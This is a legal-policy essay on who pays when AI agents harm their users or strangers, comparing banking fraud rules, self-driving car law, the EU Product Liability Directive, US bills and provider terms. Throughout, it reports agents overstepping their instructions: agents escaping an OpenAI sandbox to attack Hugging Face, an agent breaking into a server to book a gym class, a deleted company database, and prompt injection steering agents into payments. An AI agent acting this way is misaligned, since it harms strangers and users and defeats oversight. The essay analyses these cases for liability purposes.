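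Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that under current law US courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if they consider AI socially useful. Victims would instead have to show that a company was negligent in its testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. Calo thinks negligence claims can still push companies towards better testing, as they have in computer security.

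Anat Lior, who teaches law at Drexel University, told Axios that courts don't always need to look inside an AI system to find fault. If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from that alone. A court might similarly infer that something was wrong with a booking agent that broke into a server. This would make it easier for victims to prove fault without making suppliers pay for every accident, but it wouldn't determine which supplier was at fault.

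### Rylands v Fletcher and escapes from land

Some lawyers compare escaping AI agents to the water in *Rylands v Fletcher*, a nineteenth-century English case. Rylands had a reservoir built to supply his cotton mill. The workers found five old mine shafts in the reservoir's bed, but nobody knew that these had been badly filled in or that they connected to Fletcher's neighbouring mine. Water broke through twice, in 1860 and 1861, and Fletcher had to close the mine. He sued and eventually won in the House of Lords, even though Rylands hadn't known about the connection.

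Lord Blackburn had stated the rule in a lower court. A person who, for his own purposes, brings onto his land and keeps there "anything likely to do mischief if it escapes" is liable for the damage that naturally follows if it does. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Leaky sandboxes and bursting reservoirs* (2026), two then-recent reservoir disasters had killed more than 300 people, which probably affected how the judges saw the case. Later courts narrowed the rule. The type of harm must now be foreseeable, as in negligence, and in England the rule covers only isolated escapes from land.

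The comparison fits the Hugging Face incident quite well. OpenAI kept powerful agents in a sandbox for its own purposes, and the agents escaped through a flaw OpenAI apparently didn't know about and damaged someone else's property. UK Human Rights Blog notes that OpenAI might have a defence in negligence if the flaw wasn't reasonably evident, much as Rylands didn't know about the old mine workings. Strict liability would remove that defence.

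The *Rylands* rule fits the gym case badly because nothing escaped. Andrew sent his agent to the gym's website on purpose. The rule also puts liability on whoever keeps the dangerous thing, not on whoever made it. Rylands had left the building work to an engineer and contractors, but he was held liable. If an agent runs on its user's spare computer, the user might be its keeper, so the comparison, taken literally, could make Andrew strictly liable. For a hosted agent, it would point to the provider. People who cite *Rylands* as a reason to hold suppliers liable need a further argument about who counts as the keeper.

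IMDA's group also disagreed about whether AI agents are "dangerous things". Most of what agents do is harmless, and calling all of them dangerous would put one that books restaurants in the same category as a reservoir above a mine. UK Human Rights Blog says there is a case for a new form of strict liability, because victims may be unable to prove what went wrong inside an AI system, but that one is unlikely. Most of the reported incidents could already support a negligence claim, so the courts have little reason to create a new kind of claim.

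### Objections to strict liability

Critics of strict liability worry first about how much suppliers could owe. A faulty toaster can burn down a house, but an agent that finds a flaw in widely used software could damage thousands of businesses, each with its own customers. Suppliers might withdraw useful products if they had to pay for all the damage. IMDA lists several possible limits on liability, including a maximum sum, a restriction to high-risk uses or consumer products, and a limit on how far down the chain of victims it extends. Under the last limit, the supplier in Alice's case might be liable to Z, which the agent attacked directly, but not to the people whose documents Z was storing. Those people were at least as innocent as Z, so the limit would protect suppliers at the expense of some of the most deserving victims.

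Where testing works, strict liability seems to give suppliers a reason to invest in it, despite the objection that nobody would invest because the rule treats careful and careless suppliers alike. A supplier that prevents losses has fewer to pay for. In the invented example, a provider that had to pay for every loss would pay $200,000 a day, and a safeguard that prevented half the losses would save it $100,000 a day.

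The objection is stronger when an agent sometimes causes harm that no known safeguard would prevent. A careful company then pays for losses it can reduce only by offering the agent for fewer tasks or not at all. Some members of IMDA's group thought that was fair, because the company released the agent knowing it was unpredictable. Strict liability also deters less when damages would far exceed what a company could pay, since it has little more to lose from a huge accident than from a large one.

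The argument for spreading losses is harder to apply to small and open-source developers. It assumes a company with paying customers, and a developer who gives software away has no price to raise. That developer may not know who uses the software, and users can alter it in ways the developer never tested. Developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, also have less control over access. As IMDA's working document notes, a developer that runs a model on its own servers can cut off a customer's access, but it can't do that once the customer has a copy.

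Axios asks who should pay when a business builds an agent on an open model, runs it in the cloud and harms another company. Lior thinks leading AI laboratories are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but that companies that host or deploy models may deserve a share if their choices contributed to the harm. Shavit and colleagues similarly suggest that a data centre operator could bear some responsibility if it could have stopped an agent that was causing serious harm and didn't. The experts in the MIT survey gave such infrastructure companies relatively little responsibility, though they were rating AI risks in general.

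One compromise would apply strict liability only to companies that sell or host models and agents, and leave volunteers under ordinary negligence law. In the gym case, this would exempt Steinberger, who gave OpenClaw away, but could still cover Anthropic, which charged for the model. If Andrew had run a free model on his own computer, no company would have sold or hosted the model or the agent. The stranger could then have claimed only against Andrew, the gym's software supplier and some volunteers, and would have had to prove that one of them was careless.

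## What happened when banking and driving faced this choice?

Banks and their customers once argued over cash machines much as people now argue over AI agents. A customer would report a withdrawal she hadn't made, and the bank would reply that nobody could have made it without her card and PIN. She couldn't inspect the bank's computers, and the bank couldn't see what she had done with her card. Countries disagreed about which of them should bear the loss.

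### Disputed withdrawals in Britain and America

When a customer in the United States disputed a withdrawal, the bank usually paid. The Cambridge security researcher Ross Anderson, in *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993), traces this to *Judd v Citibank*, in which the court believed a customer who said she had not withdrawn the money over the bank's experts. The Federal Reserve then required banks to refund disputed transactions unless they could prove fraud by the customer. Some customers made false claims, but by one estimate that Anderson quotes, these cost the average American bank only about $15,000 a year.

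British banks denied that their systems were ever at fault. When customers complained of "phantom withdrawals", the banks told them that they were lying or mistaken, or that a friend or relative must have used the card.

Anderson argues that this policy also hid the banks' own failures from them. English banks reasoned that a computer security problem would produce disputed withdrawals all over the country, so they took a withdrawal near a customer's home as a sign that the customer had been careless. If a bank employee stole a customer's card and PIN and used them at a machine near the customer's home, the bank would treat the withdrawal as evidence against the customer. Branches also turned complaints away, so the banks had no central record to search for patterns, and dishonest employees knew they were unlikely to be caught.

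In June 1992 the minister responsible for banks claimed that errors affected at most two of the three million withdrawals made each day. Pressure from a lawsuit soon pushed that estimate up to one in 34,000, and Anderson guessed the rate was one in 10,000. At Anderson's rate, about one in four people who used a cash machine every week for 50 years would run into a problem.

Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), claims that American banks spent less on security than European ones but suffered much less fraud, because they spent the money more effectively. Anderson and Moore, in *The Economics of Information Security*, attribute this to moral hazard among the banks. British bank staff knew that nobody would take complaints seriously, so they became careless.

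This is good evidence that a supplier can become careless when its customers bear the losses, but weaker evidence of how much the liability rule mattered. The countries' banks also differed in other ways, and Anderson did his research as an expert for hundreds of customers who were suing British banks. His explanation is still plausible because he identifies how the carelessness arose.

The same thing could happen with AI agents. A provider that can blame every complaint on a badly worded prompt has little reason to collect complaints, and the user usually lacks the records to prove it wrong. But a victim of a phantom withdrawal might have had nothing to do with it, whereas the user of an agent did set it to work. Making the provider explain what happened seems fair in both cases, but making it pay whenever it can't prove fraud by the user is harder to justify for agents.

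### What an American customer can lose

The American rules are in Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and covers debit cards and other electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts. It limits how much a customer can lose to a transfer she didn't authorise, and the limit depends on how quickly she reports the problem.

eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* currently limits a consumer's liability to $50 if she tells her bank within two business days of learning that her card is missing. If she takes longer, the limit is $500. She also has 60 days from the date the bank sends a statement to report any unauthorised transfer that appears on it. If she misses that deadline, her liability is unlimited for later transfers that the bank can show a timely report would have prevented.

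The timing of each transfer also affects how much the customer loses. *Comment for 1005.6 Liability of Consumer for Unauthorized Transfers*, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, gives the example of a customer who learns on Monday that someone has stolen her card and reports it on Friday. If the thief takes $100 on Tuesday and $600 on Thursday, she is liable for $500. If he takes $600 on Tuesday and $100 on Thursday, she is liable for $150, because she bears no more than $50 of the losses from the first two business days.

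Her carelessness doesn't raise these limits, even if she wrote the PIN on the card, and the bank can't raise them by contract. Under the rule, she should report the problem promptly, which takes no technical skill. As earlier evidence showed, people are poor at recognising a dangerous step before it happens, but they can often see that money is missing.

The rule is much harsher if the customer gave someone else access to her account. According to the CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, if she gives a family member or co-worker the means to make transfers and that person exceeds their authority, she is fully liable until she tells the bank that the person may no longer make transfers. The table applies these rules to a $3,000 transfer.

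| How the $3,000 left the account | The most the customer can lose |
|---|---|
| A thief used her card, and she told the bank within two business days of learning of the theft | $50 |
| A thief used her card, and she told the bank later, but within 60 days of the statement | $500 |
| A thief took it more than 60 days after a statement showing an earlier theft that she hadn't reported | $3,000 |
| She gave her brother the card and PIN to send $30, and he sent $3,000 | $3,000 |
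| She gave an AI agent her password to send $30, and it sent $3,000 | Probably $3,000 |

Lawyers disagree about the last row. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), an American law firm's briefing, calls it "largely settled" that a customer who gives her credentials to a human or an AI is responsible to the bank for what follows, unless she had withdrawn the permission and told the bank, or the bank had breached its own security procedures. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) concludes only that she may be liable. The association represents banks, which would benefit if Goodwin is right, so its doubts deserve some weight.

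The doubt arises because Regulation E's rule is about giving access to a "person", which it defines as a human being or an organisation, and an AI agent is neither. The bank could still argue that the customer should bear the loss. If the agent is a hosted assistant, the bank could argue that she gave her password to the company running it. If she runs OpenClaw at home, there is no such company, but the bank could argue that she made the transfer herself using software, as she might have done with a web browser.

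Her case might be stronger after a prompt injection. A transfer counts as unauthorised if whoever made it got the card or password from the customer by fraud. But an attacker who hides instructions in a web page may never get her password, because the agent uses it for him. Chargeflow, which sells software for handling payment disputes, found no CFPB rule or guidance on AI agents as of November 2026.

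Oddly, under these rules a customer who writes her PIN on her card and leaves it on a bus loses at most $50 if she reports it promptly, while one who gives an agent her password with careful instructions could lose everything in the account. Telling the agent to stop may not protect her, because the rule depends on whether she has told the bank.

She may do better to give the agent a credit card. American law lets her dispute charges for goods she didn't accept or that the shop didn't deliver as agreed, and the Consumer Bankers Association notes that card networks voluntarily waive customers' liability for unauthorised payments. But an agent's purchase may not count as unauthorised, because the law excludes purchases by anyone with "actual, implied, or apparent authority" to use the card. The association also warns that agents looking for a lower price may pay through newer systems, such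 as those built on cryptocurrency, that lack these protections.

Goodwin points out that when a customer wins a dispute over goods, the merchant usually bears the loss, not the card issuer. If an agent orders 500 apples instead of five, the shop may have to pay the refund even though it filled the agent's order correctly.

### British refunds for people who were deceived

Regulation E's limits apply only when someone other than the customer starts the transfer, so they don't cover a person who sends her savings to a fraudster posing as her bank. In Britain this is called authorised push payment (APP) fraud, and until October 2024 victims there relied on a voluntary refund code.

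Since 7 October 2024, payment firms have had to refund eligible victims. Which?'s *One year of the bank transfer fraud scheme* reports that they must do so within five business days in all but exceptional cases. The limit is £85,000 a claim. The Paypers' *Lenders reimburse GBP 173 million in APP fraud claims under new regime* reports that the regulator first proposed £415,000 and lowered the limit after the industry objected. According to the broadcaster LBC, customers lose their right to a refund if they have been grossly negligent, so ordinary carelessness doesn't disqualify them.

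The victim's bank and the bank that received the money share the cost of the refund, normally half each. Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026) describes both the shared liability and the compulsory refunds as new. Splitting the cost gives the receiving bank a reason to look for accounts that fraudsters use, which a victim cannot check. The victim claims from her own bank, so she doesn't have to work out which bank was more at fault.

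The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) reported that victims got back £173 million in the first year, or 88% of the money lost. Firms closed 82% of claims within five business days and rejected 3% because the customer had not taken enough care over the payment or the claim. But only about 188,000 of the 269,000 claims fell within the rules, so roughly three in ten claims carried no right to a refund under those rules.

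On 1 July 2026 the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) published an independent evaluation by the consultancy Frontier Economics. The PSR reported that the policy had reduced losses by an estimated £73 million a year and the number of scams by nearly 35,000. Firms were refunding 97% of claims within the rules and 65% of all claims, up from 54%. The firms with the most fraud beforehand had improved the most, as one would expect if having to pay made them more careful. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) is more cautious. It found that short-term benefits exceeded costs, but that results varied between firms and some fraud may have shifted to payments outside the rules.

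These results also bear on whether people become careless when someone else pays. FStech's *PSR reveals 88% of money lost to APP scams reimbursed* (2025) reports that after the first year the PSR saw no indication that people were "significantly less cautious". The regulator still saw no evidence of significant moral hazard after the independent evaluation, according to A&O Shearman's *UK PSR independent review of APP reimbursement policy finds reduction in payment fraud* (2026). The regulator was assessing its own policy, and a small change in behaviour would be hard to detect, but the evidence counts against the claim that protecting users must make them reckless. People still have reasons to be careful, because being defrauded is unpleasant even with a refund, and nobody can be sure of getting one.

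The result is less certain to apply to agents. Connecting an agent to one more account saves time, while falling for a scam offers no such benefit, so a user who expects a refund has more to gain from taking the risk than a scam victim does.

Many agent failures would also fall outside the British rules. If an agent overspends at a genuine shop, there is no fraudster and so no APP fraud. If a fraudster deceives the agent but not its user, a bank could question whether the user was deceived. Chargeflow mentions a UK Treasury consultation on agentic payments.

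### A driver who isn't driving

Britain has also divided responsibility for cars that drive themselves. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a vehicle to drive itself, but a company must take responsibility for how it drives. A person who could take the controls from their seat but leaves the driving to the authorised system is the "user-in-charge". If the car runs a red light, that person cannot be prosecuted for it. Regulators can instead act against the company, for example by fining it or suspending the authorisation.

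The user-in-charge keeps duties unrelated to steering or braking, such as insuring the vehicle, keeping it roadworthy and making sure that children wear seat belts. They must also be fit to drive and must take over when the car signals them to. They lose their immunity if they haven't taken over by the end of the warning period.

The Act sets conditions for these warnings that most AI agents' approval prompts would not meet. The user must be able to perceive the warning and have enough time to prepare. The car must keep driving safely and legally in the meantime, and must cope safely if the user never responds. By contrast, a coding agent's prompt to run "setup.py" does not show the user the danger.

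If a vehicle isn't authorised to drive itself, the Act also makes it an offence to market it in a way likely to mislead people into thinking it can. Agent providers advertise agents that work alone, but tell users in their terms to supervise them.

The immunity covers only criminal offences, and the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 deals with compensation. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must pay the injured person, who doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. The insurer can then claim from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. IMDA's working group considered a similar arrangement for AI agents.

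An owner can lose some of this protection by failing to install a software update that they knew, or should have known, was safety-critical. Suppose a missing update directly causes an accident that does £20,000 of harm to the owner and £50,000 to a pedestrian. The insurance policy may exclude the owner's £20,000. The insurer must still pay the pedestrian £50,000, but it can recover that sum from the owner if the policy allows. Making prohibited changes to the software can have the same consequences.

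The 2018 Act's insurance rules came into force in April 2021, but they apply only to vehicles that the government has recognised as able to drive themselves, and it had recognised none when Parliament passed the 2024 Act. That Act became law in May 2024 and comes into force in stages. The government's timetable allowed pilots of driverless passenger services from spring 2026 and sets full implementation for the second half of 2027, so private drivers can't yet rely on the immunity. Driving therefore offers a detailed plan for sharing responsibility, but not yet the years of experience and some measured results that banking has.

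### How far the comparison goes

In both fields, laypeople have a few specific duties, such as reporting a stolen card, taking over the car after a clear warning or installing an update. A customer doesn't have to monitor her bank's computers, and a user-in-charge doesn't have to watch the road in case the car makes a mistake. Agent providers could define users' duties just as narrowly, but other features of banking and driving are harder to copy.

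One difference is that a bank can often reverse or refund a payment. A refund makes the customer whole even if it only moves the loss to a bank or a shop. Some agent failures can also be reversed. Railway, for example, could restore PocketOS's database after it was deleted. But nobody can take back a medical record that an agent has emailed to a stranger, and no obvious sum would make up for it.

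The government authorises a self-driving car for particular locations and circumstances, such as motorways, and testers can examine how it behaves there. A general AI agent, by contrast, may book a class in the morning and edit a company's accounts in the afternoon. Nobody can test every website and tool it might use, so a regulator would struggle to define where a user could safely leave it unsupervised.

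Drivers must also have insurance. Insurers collect premiums from many motorists and know from long experience what accidents cost, while an agent's user may have no insurance at all. Losses from a flaw that many agents share would be harder to insure than ordinary collisions.

Neither system would have done much for the stranger in the gym case, who lost a place in a queue. There was no payment to refund, and the 2018 Act covers only death, injury and damage to property.

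The comparison works best for agents with narrow tasks. Goodwin reports that Visa now requires companies offering agent payments to register, verify the user's instructions, enforce limits that match them and keep records. An agent that can only buy groceries through such a company, for up to $100 a week, has a defined domain, and its mistaken purchases can usually be refunded. A user could reasonably let it run unsupervised and report anything that went wrong. If she also gave it access to her email account and a terminal, the refund rules would not cover harm it caused through them.

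## What do law and contracts make users answer for today?

No European Union or US federal law specifically sets out when a private person must pay for harm her AI agent does to a stranger. As of December 2026, a court would mostly apply general rules such as negligence. New European rules make it easier to claim against the companies that supply agents, but those companies' contracts make the user responsible for what the agent does. These contracts can shift costs to the user, though they can't take away a stranger's right to sue.

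### Product liability in the European Union

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, whether installed or used over the internet, and AI system developers as manufacturers. Liability is strict, but victims must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them a type of loss the Directive covers. They can claim even if they have never used the product.

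A product is defective if it is less safe than the law requires or than people can rightly expect. According to the Directive's introductory text, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable when that behaviour causes harm. A company therefore can't escape liability for an agent's overreach just because nobody told the agent to take the harmful step. The company has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although countries can restrict it.

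Only human beings can claim under the Directive, and only for death, injury, damage to property, or the loss or corruption of data. It excludes property used exclusively for work and data used for work. A purely financial loss or a breach of privacy is not enough by itself.

| What a defective agent does | Can the victim claim under the Directive? |
|---|---|
| Deletes its user's family photographs | Yes |
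| Deletes a stranger's family photographs | Yes |
| Deletes a company's customer database | No, because the victim is a company and the data is for work |
| Makes a stranger's tax return public | Not for the breach of privacy alone |
| Spends its user's savings on plane tickets | Probably not, because the loss is purely financial |
| Cancels a stranger's place in a gym queue | No |

The Directive would therefore have done little for most of the victims in this year's incidents. PocketOS is a company, and so is the cloud provider Z in IMDA's hypothetical. Z's customers lost privacy and money, not data. These victims can still use other laws, such as negligence or data protection law, which the Directive leaves in place.

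A user who loses her photographs may receive less compensation than she expects. The Directive covers material losses, such as the cost of recovering the files. If she can restore them free from a backup, she has no such loss. Compensation for their sentimental value depends on national law.

Where the Directive does apply, it eases a problem that worried IMDA's working group: victims can rarely find out what went wrong inside a model. Once a victim shows that a claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the harm. If an agent deleted every photograph when asked to remove duplicates, that could well count as an obvious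 malfunction.

Courts also presume causation when a product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect. If a victim still faces excessive difficulty proving the case after disclosure, for example because the technology is complex, they need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions, but it must produce the evidence, and it is the party most likely to have the agent's records.

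### The user's own fault

A court can reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person's own fault contributed to the harm. The Directive's introductory text gives the example of someone who negligently fails to install an update that would have prevented the harm. A user who clicked through a clear warning about deleting her files might also lose part of her compensation.

A user's carelessness can reduce what a manufacturer owes her, but not what it owes other people. Suppose an agent destroys private files, the loss is €10,000, and a court attributes 30% of it to the user's carelessness. She might receive €7,000 if the files were hers, but the manufacturer would owe a neighbour the full €10,000 if they were his. The manufacturer could then try to recover a share from the user under national law. Similarly, a manufacturer can't reduce its liability to a victim of prompt injection by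 blaming the attacker who exploited its product's weakness.

The Directive doesn't make a private person liable as a manufacturer merely for giving an agent tasks. A neighbour who wants to sue her has to do so under ordinary national law, and usually has to prove that she was careless.

### Free software and late laws

The Directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. This would probably protect a volunteer who published an assistant like OpenClaw. It wouldn't protect a company that built the same code into a paid product, because that company answers for defects in the free components it uses. It also wouldn't protect the seller of a defective model that the user connects to the free software. Supplying software in exchange for personal data can count as commercial activity, even if the user pays nothing.

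Directives take effect through national laws, and EU countries had until 9 December 2026 to pass theirs. Countries often miss such deadlines, and Germany's cabinet approved its draft law only in December 2025, a year before this deadline. If a country is late, a victim generally can't rely on the Directive itself against a private company. The courts must still interpret existing national law in line with the Directive as far as they can, and the victim may have a claim against the state for the delay.

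Products already on the market on 9 December remain under the 1985 rules, and lawyers disagreed for decades about whether those rules covered software. This matters for agents because a hosted assistant may have been on sale for a year and updated every week. A large enough update could bring it under the new rules, but courts have not yet decided how large the update must be.

### Why a private user is not a "deployer"

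The EU's AI Act regulates how companies build, sell and use AI systems. It defines a deployer as a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. Alice uses her agent to book a class for herself, so she isn't a deployer. If she used the same agent to book classes for clients of her coaching business, she would be one.

Most of the Act's duties for deployers concern high-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants. Once these rules start to apply, businesses using such systems will have to follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the systems and keep records. A booking assistant would rarely be high-risk, so even the coach would have few duties under this part of the Act.

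Alice could still be liable even though she falls outside the definition, because the Act sets regulatory duties and penalties but doesn't determine who compensates a victim. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate AI Liability Directive, which was meant to ease claims based on fault and could have applied to users as well as suppliers.

### "The AI did it" in American courts

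California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It makes no exception for private people who use AI, so it covers Alice as well as the company that supplied her agent.

The law leaves every other defence in place. Alice could still offer evidence that she couldn't have foreseen the break-in, that nothing she did caused it, or that somebody else was more at fault. These arguments can come close to the forbidden one. Alice couldn't defend herself by saying that her agent acted on its own, but she could say that no reasonable person would have expected it to attack a server. The law therefore changes little for a careful private user. It has more effect on a company that wants to treat its software as a separate party, as Air Canada tried to do with its chatbot.

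*It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), by the law firm Dickinson Wright, reaches a similar conclusion about American law generally. It explains that the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US agency law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it. The firm warns businesses that they can't disclaim responsibility for what an agent does on its own. The rule could apply to private users too, but it would only attribute the agent's action to Alice. In a negligence claim, the victim would still have to show that she had used the agent carelessly.

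It is easier to hold users responsible for contracts their agents make. Dickinson Wright notes that under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), which nearly every US state has adopted, an agent can bind its user to a contract that no human reviewed. If Alice's agent orders 500 apples, Alice is probably bound by the order.

The same law lets customers reverse some mistaken transactions, and a provider can't remove this right by contract, according to Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025). The rule applies when an individual makes an error in dealing with someone else's automated system and that system gives her no chance to prevent or correct it. It plainly covers a person who types 500 instead of five into a shop's automated checkout. It is less clear whether the rule covers her when her own agent types 500, because the error may not count as hers.

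### Computer crime and the sleeping user

The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), is a poor fit for break-ins by AI agents. Johnson (2026) explains in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that prosecutors must prove the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. Alice was asleep and didn't know that her agent was breaking into Z's servers, so she would have a strong defence. Britain's Computer Misuse Act similarly requires that the defendant intended the access and knew it was unauthorised.

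Leonard Bailey, who used to head the US Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not use the current CFAA to bring charges over the laboratories' incidents. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, argues that the first company whose agents hacked someone could say it hadn't known they could do that, but that a company can't say so after the second, third or fourth time.

Kajunju's argument shows that the companies knew of a risk. It less clearly shows that they knew about a particular break-in while it was happening, which the Justice Department's guidance requires prosecutors to be ready to prove. The argument is weaker still against a private user, who has no test results to read and may never have heard of the incidents. But she would have the necessary knowledge if she read in the log that her agent had logged in with a stranger's password and then told it to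 carry on.

Victims can also bring civil claims under the CFAA, but only if they lost at least $5,000, according to Dickinson Wright. The stranger in the gym queue would fall far short of that. The firm describes two early lawsuits over AI agents, both against OpenAI rather than a user. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a non-profit, sued under California's computer-crime and unfair-competition laws. Florida's attorney general sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, and wants the court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards that a third party has approved.

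At a Senate hearing in September, the law professor Paul Ohm suggested replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the Hugging Face attack. He said the result would read like a criminal indictment with a confession in it. Johnson's account shows that the substitution doesn't work under present law because an employee who breaks into a computer knows what he is doing, while no human at OpenAI had asked for the attack.

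### The AI Agent Accountability Act

On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced a bill to close this gap. According to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, the bill would set separate tests for those who run agents and those who build them.

| | Operator | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| What it must have known | That it was running an AI agent | That the agent could hack, or it had reason to know this |
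| What must have gone wrong | The agent "recklessly causes" damage or loss by hacking | The developer did not put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place |
| Consequence | Liability under the CFAA | Criminal and civil liability |

The developer's test resembles negligence. After this summer's disclosures, most disputes with a leading laboratory would be about whether its safeguards were reasonable.

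An operator's liability depends largely on who has to be reckless. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* quotes a newspaper article in which Hawley previewed the bill and wrote that users would be liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way". In criminal law, recklessness generally means consciously ignoring a serious and unjustified risk. Alice did not do this, because she told her agent to ask before any sensitive step. Someone who switched off every safeguard after the same agent had already broken into one website might well have.

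In MeriTalk's summary, however, the agent must act recklessly, while the operator only has to run it knowingly. A court can't examine an AI agent's state of mind as it would a person's, so it might instead ask whether a human who did the same thing would have been reckless. A human who broke into a server to book a gym class would have been, and Alice knew she was running an agent. On that reading, she could be guilty of computer crime because of what her agent did while she slept.

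That can hardly be what the senators want. They say they are targeting big technology companies, and Murphy spoke of prison for those companies' heads. But Hawley's article also mentioned users, and a private person who runs an agent at home may count as an "operator". A clear requirement that the operator personally ignored a known risk would solve the problem.

*AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported on the day of the announcement that the senators had introduced the bill, but MeriTalk reported only that they had announced it. On 9 November, Dickinson Wright still treated the bill as a proposal and wrote that the United States had no federal statute on AI agent liability.

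### Other plans in Washington

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, has taken a different approach with the AI AGENT Act, which he published in draft on 29 June 2026. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), he introduced it as S. 5051 on 21 July, the day OpenAI reported that its agents had carried out the Hugging Face attack.

The bill mostly aims to give people agents they can trust. In a summary of the June draft, the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) describes "custodial user agents", which act online for a person and in her best interests. Large online platforms would have to give these agents access. According to FindKnowDo's *Senator Warner Circulates Draft Bill on AI Agents*, the companies that provide them would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), act as a prudent person would, and keep real-time records that the user can review. They could not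 pass their authority to other agents without the user's specific consent. CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* (2026) compares the standard to that of a fiduciary, such as a trustee, who must put another person's interests first.

No contract could waive the fiduciary-like duties, so a provider couldn't use its terms to shift them to the user. The records would also help the user show what the agent did and why she had no chance to stop it. But a duty of loyalty to the user gives outsiders little protection. An agent that removes a stranger from a waiting list to move its user up is loyal in a narrow sense. The draft partly addresses this by letting platforms block an agent that repeatedly enables malicious activity, but that wouldn't protect the first victims.

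The White House prefers voluntary commitments by the companies. Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, reports that the White House calls its safety pledge "morally binding", and that Senator Richard Blumenthal dismissed the pledge because companies could stop being morally bound. MeriTalk adds that President Trump has repeatedly rejected further AI regulation. While Congress has passed nothing, American victims must rely mainly on lawsuits under existing law for compensation, so courts will probably decide users' share of responsibility case by case.

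### Singapore and Britain

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which IMDA published in January 2026, is voluntary guidance for organisations and does not make users liable. Under the heading "enable end-user responsibility", it says organisations should tell users what an agent can do, what data it can reach and what they remain responsible for, and should train staff who use agents at work. A company that gives its users none of this has a weaker case for blaming them later.

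Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), doubts that governance by end users is always workable and puts the main burden on organisations. According to lawandkoffee's *The Contract You Signed Before Your AI Agent Existed*, the ICO confirmed in January 2026 that organisations remain fully responsible for data protection when they deploy agents, even if a supplier controls the technology.

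British and EU data protection law doesn't apply to a person's purely personal or household activities. If Alice's agent sorts her address book, she doesn't owe the people in it the duties a company would. But European judges have held that this exemption doesn't cover publishing other people's details online for anyone to see. Those rulings concerned people who chose to publish, so it is uncertain how judges would treat a user whose agent did so unasked.

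Businesses get less leniency almost everywhere. The Australian firm Astris Law reports that courts in Australia and abroad consistently attribute an automated system's actions to the business using it. The hotel booking site Trivago, for example, paid A$44.7 million in penalties for conduct that included how its algorithm ranked hotels.

### What private users agree to

Agent providers write their terms to put the risk on the customer. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) include a section on "dots", its autonomous agents, and related features. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to such documents, dates it to 30 September 2026. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) use "Actions" to mean anything the software does on the user's behalf.

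| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible for what the agent does? | The user, for its actions and for the content it shares on her behalf | The user, for "all Actions" |
| What must the user do? | Give clear instructions, set appropriate limits, and review actions and communications | Confirm the accuracy of outputs and Actions independently before relying on them |
| What about money? | The user is responsible for transactions, and must monitor her accounts and report errors promptly | The general rule applies, and she must not rely on Actions to trade securities |
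| What warnings does she get? | She uses connected apps at her own risk, and should enable only those she knows and trusts | Actions may contain errors or not work as she intended, and she uses them solely at her own risk |

In its section, OpenAI asks for oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences". This assumes that users can tell in advance what the consequences might be, which is hard when the task is as ordinary as Andrew's gym booking. OpenAI also tells users to review their apps' terms and privacy policies, which few people will do. The duty to watch one's accounts and report errors is more realistic, and resembles what is already expected of customers under American banking rules.

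Anthropic limits what it will pay a consumer for all her losses combined to $100 or what she paid in the previous six months, whichever is greater. At $20 a month, six months' fees come to $120. If the agent destroyed data that cost $5,000 to recover, she would bear at least $4,880 herself, assuming the limit was valid.

She also promises to cover Anthropic's losses, including legal fees, when they arise from her use of the service or its Actions. This indemnity has no upper limit. Suppose Z won $50,000 from Anthropic after a break-in by Alice's agent. On the wording of the clause, Anthropic could ask Alice for the $50,000 and its legal fees, even though it built the model and her instruction was innocent. The terms also forbid using Actions to gain unauthorised access to a system. Alice could reply that she never used the agent for that purpose, but the indemnity is broad enough to apply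 even if she didn't breach the terms.

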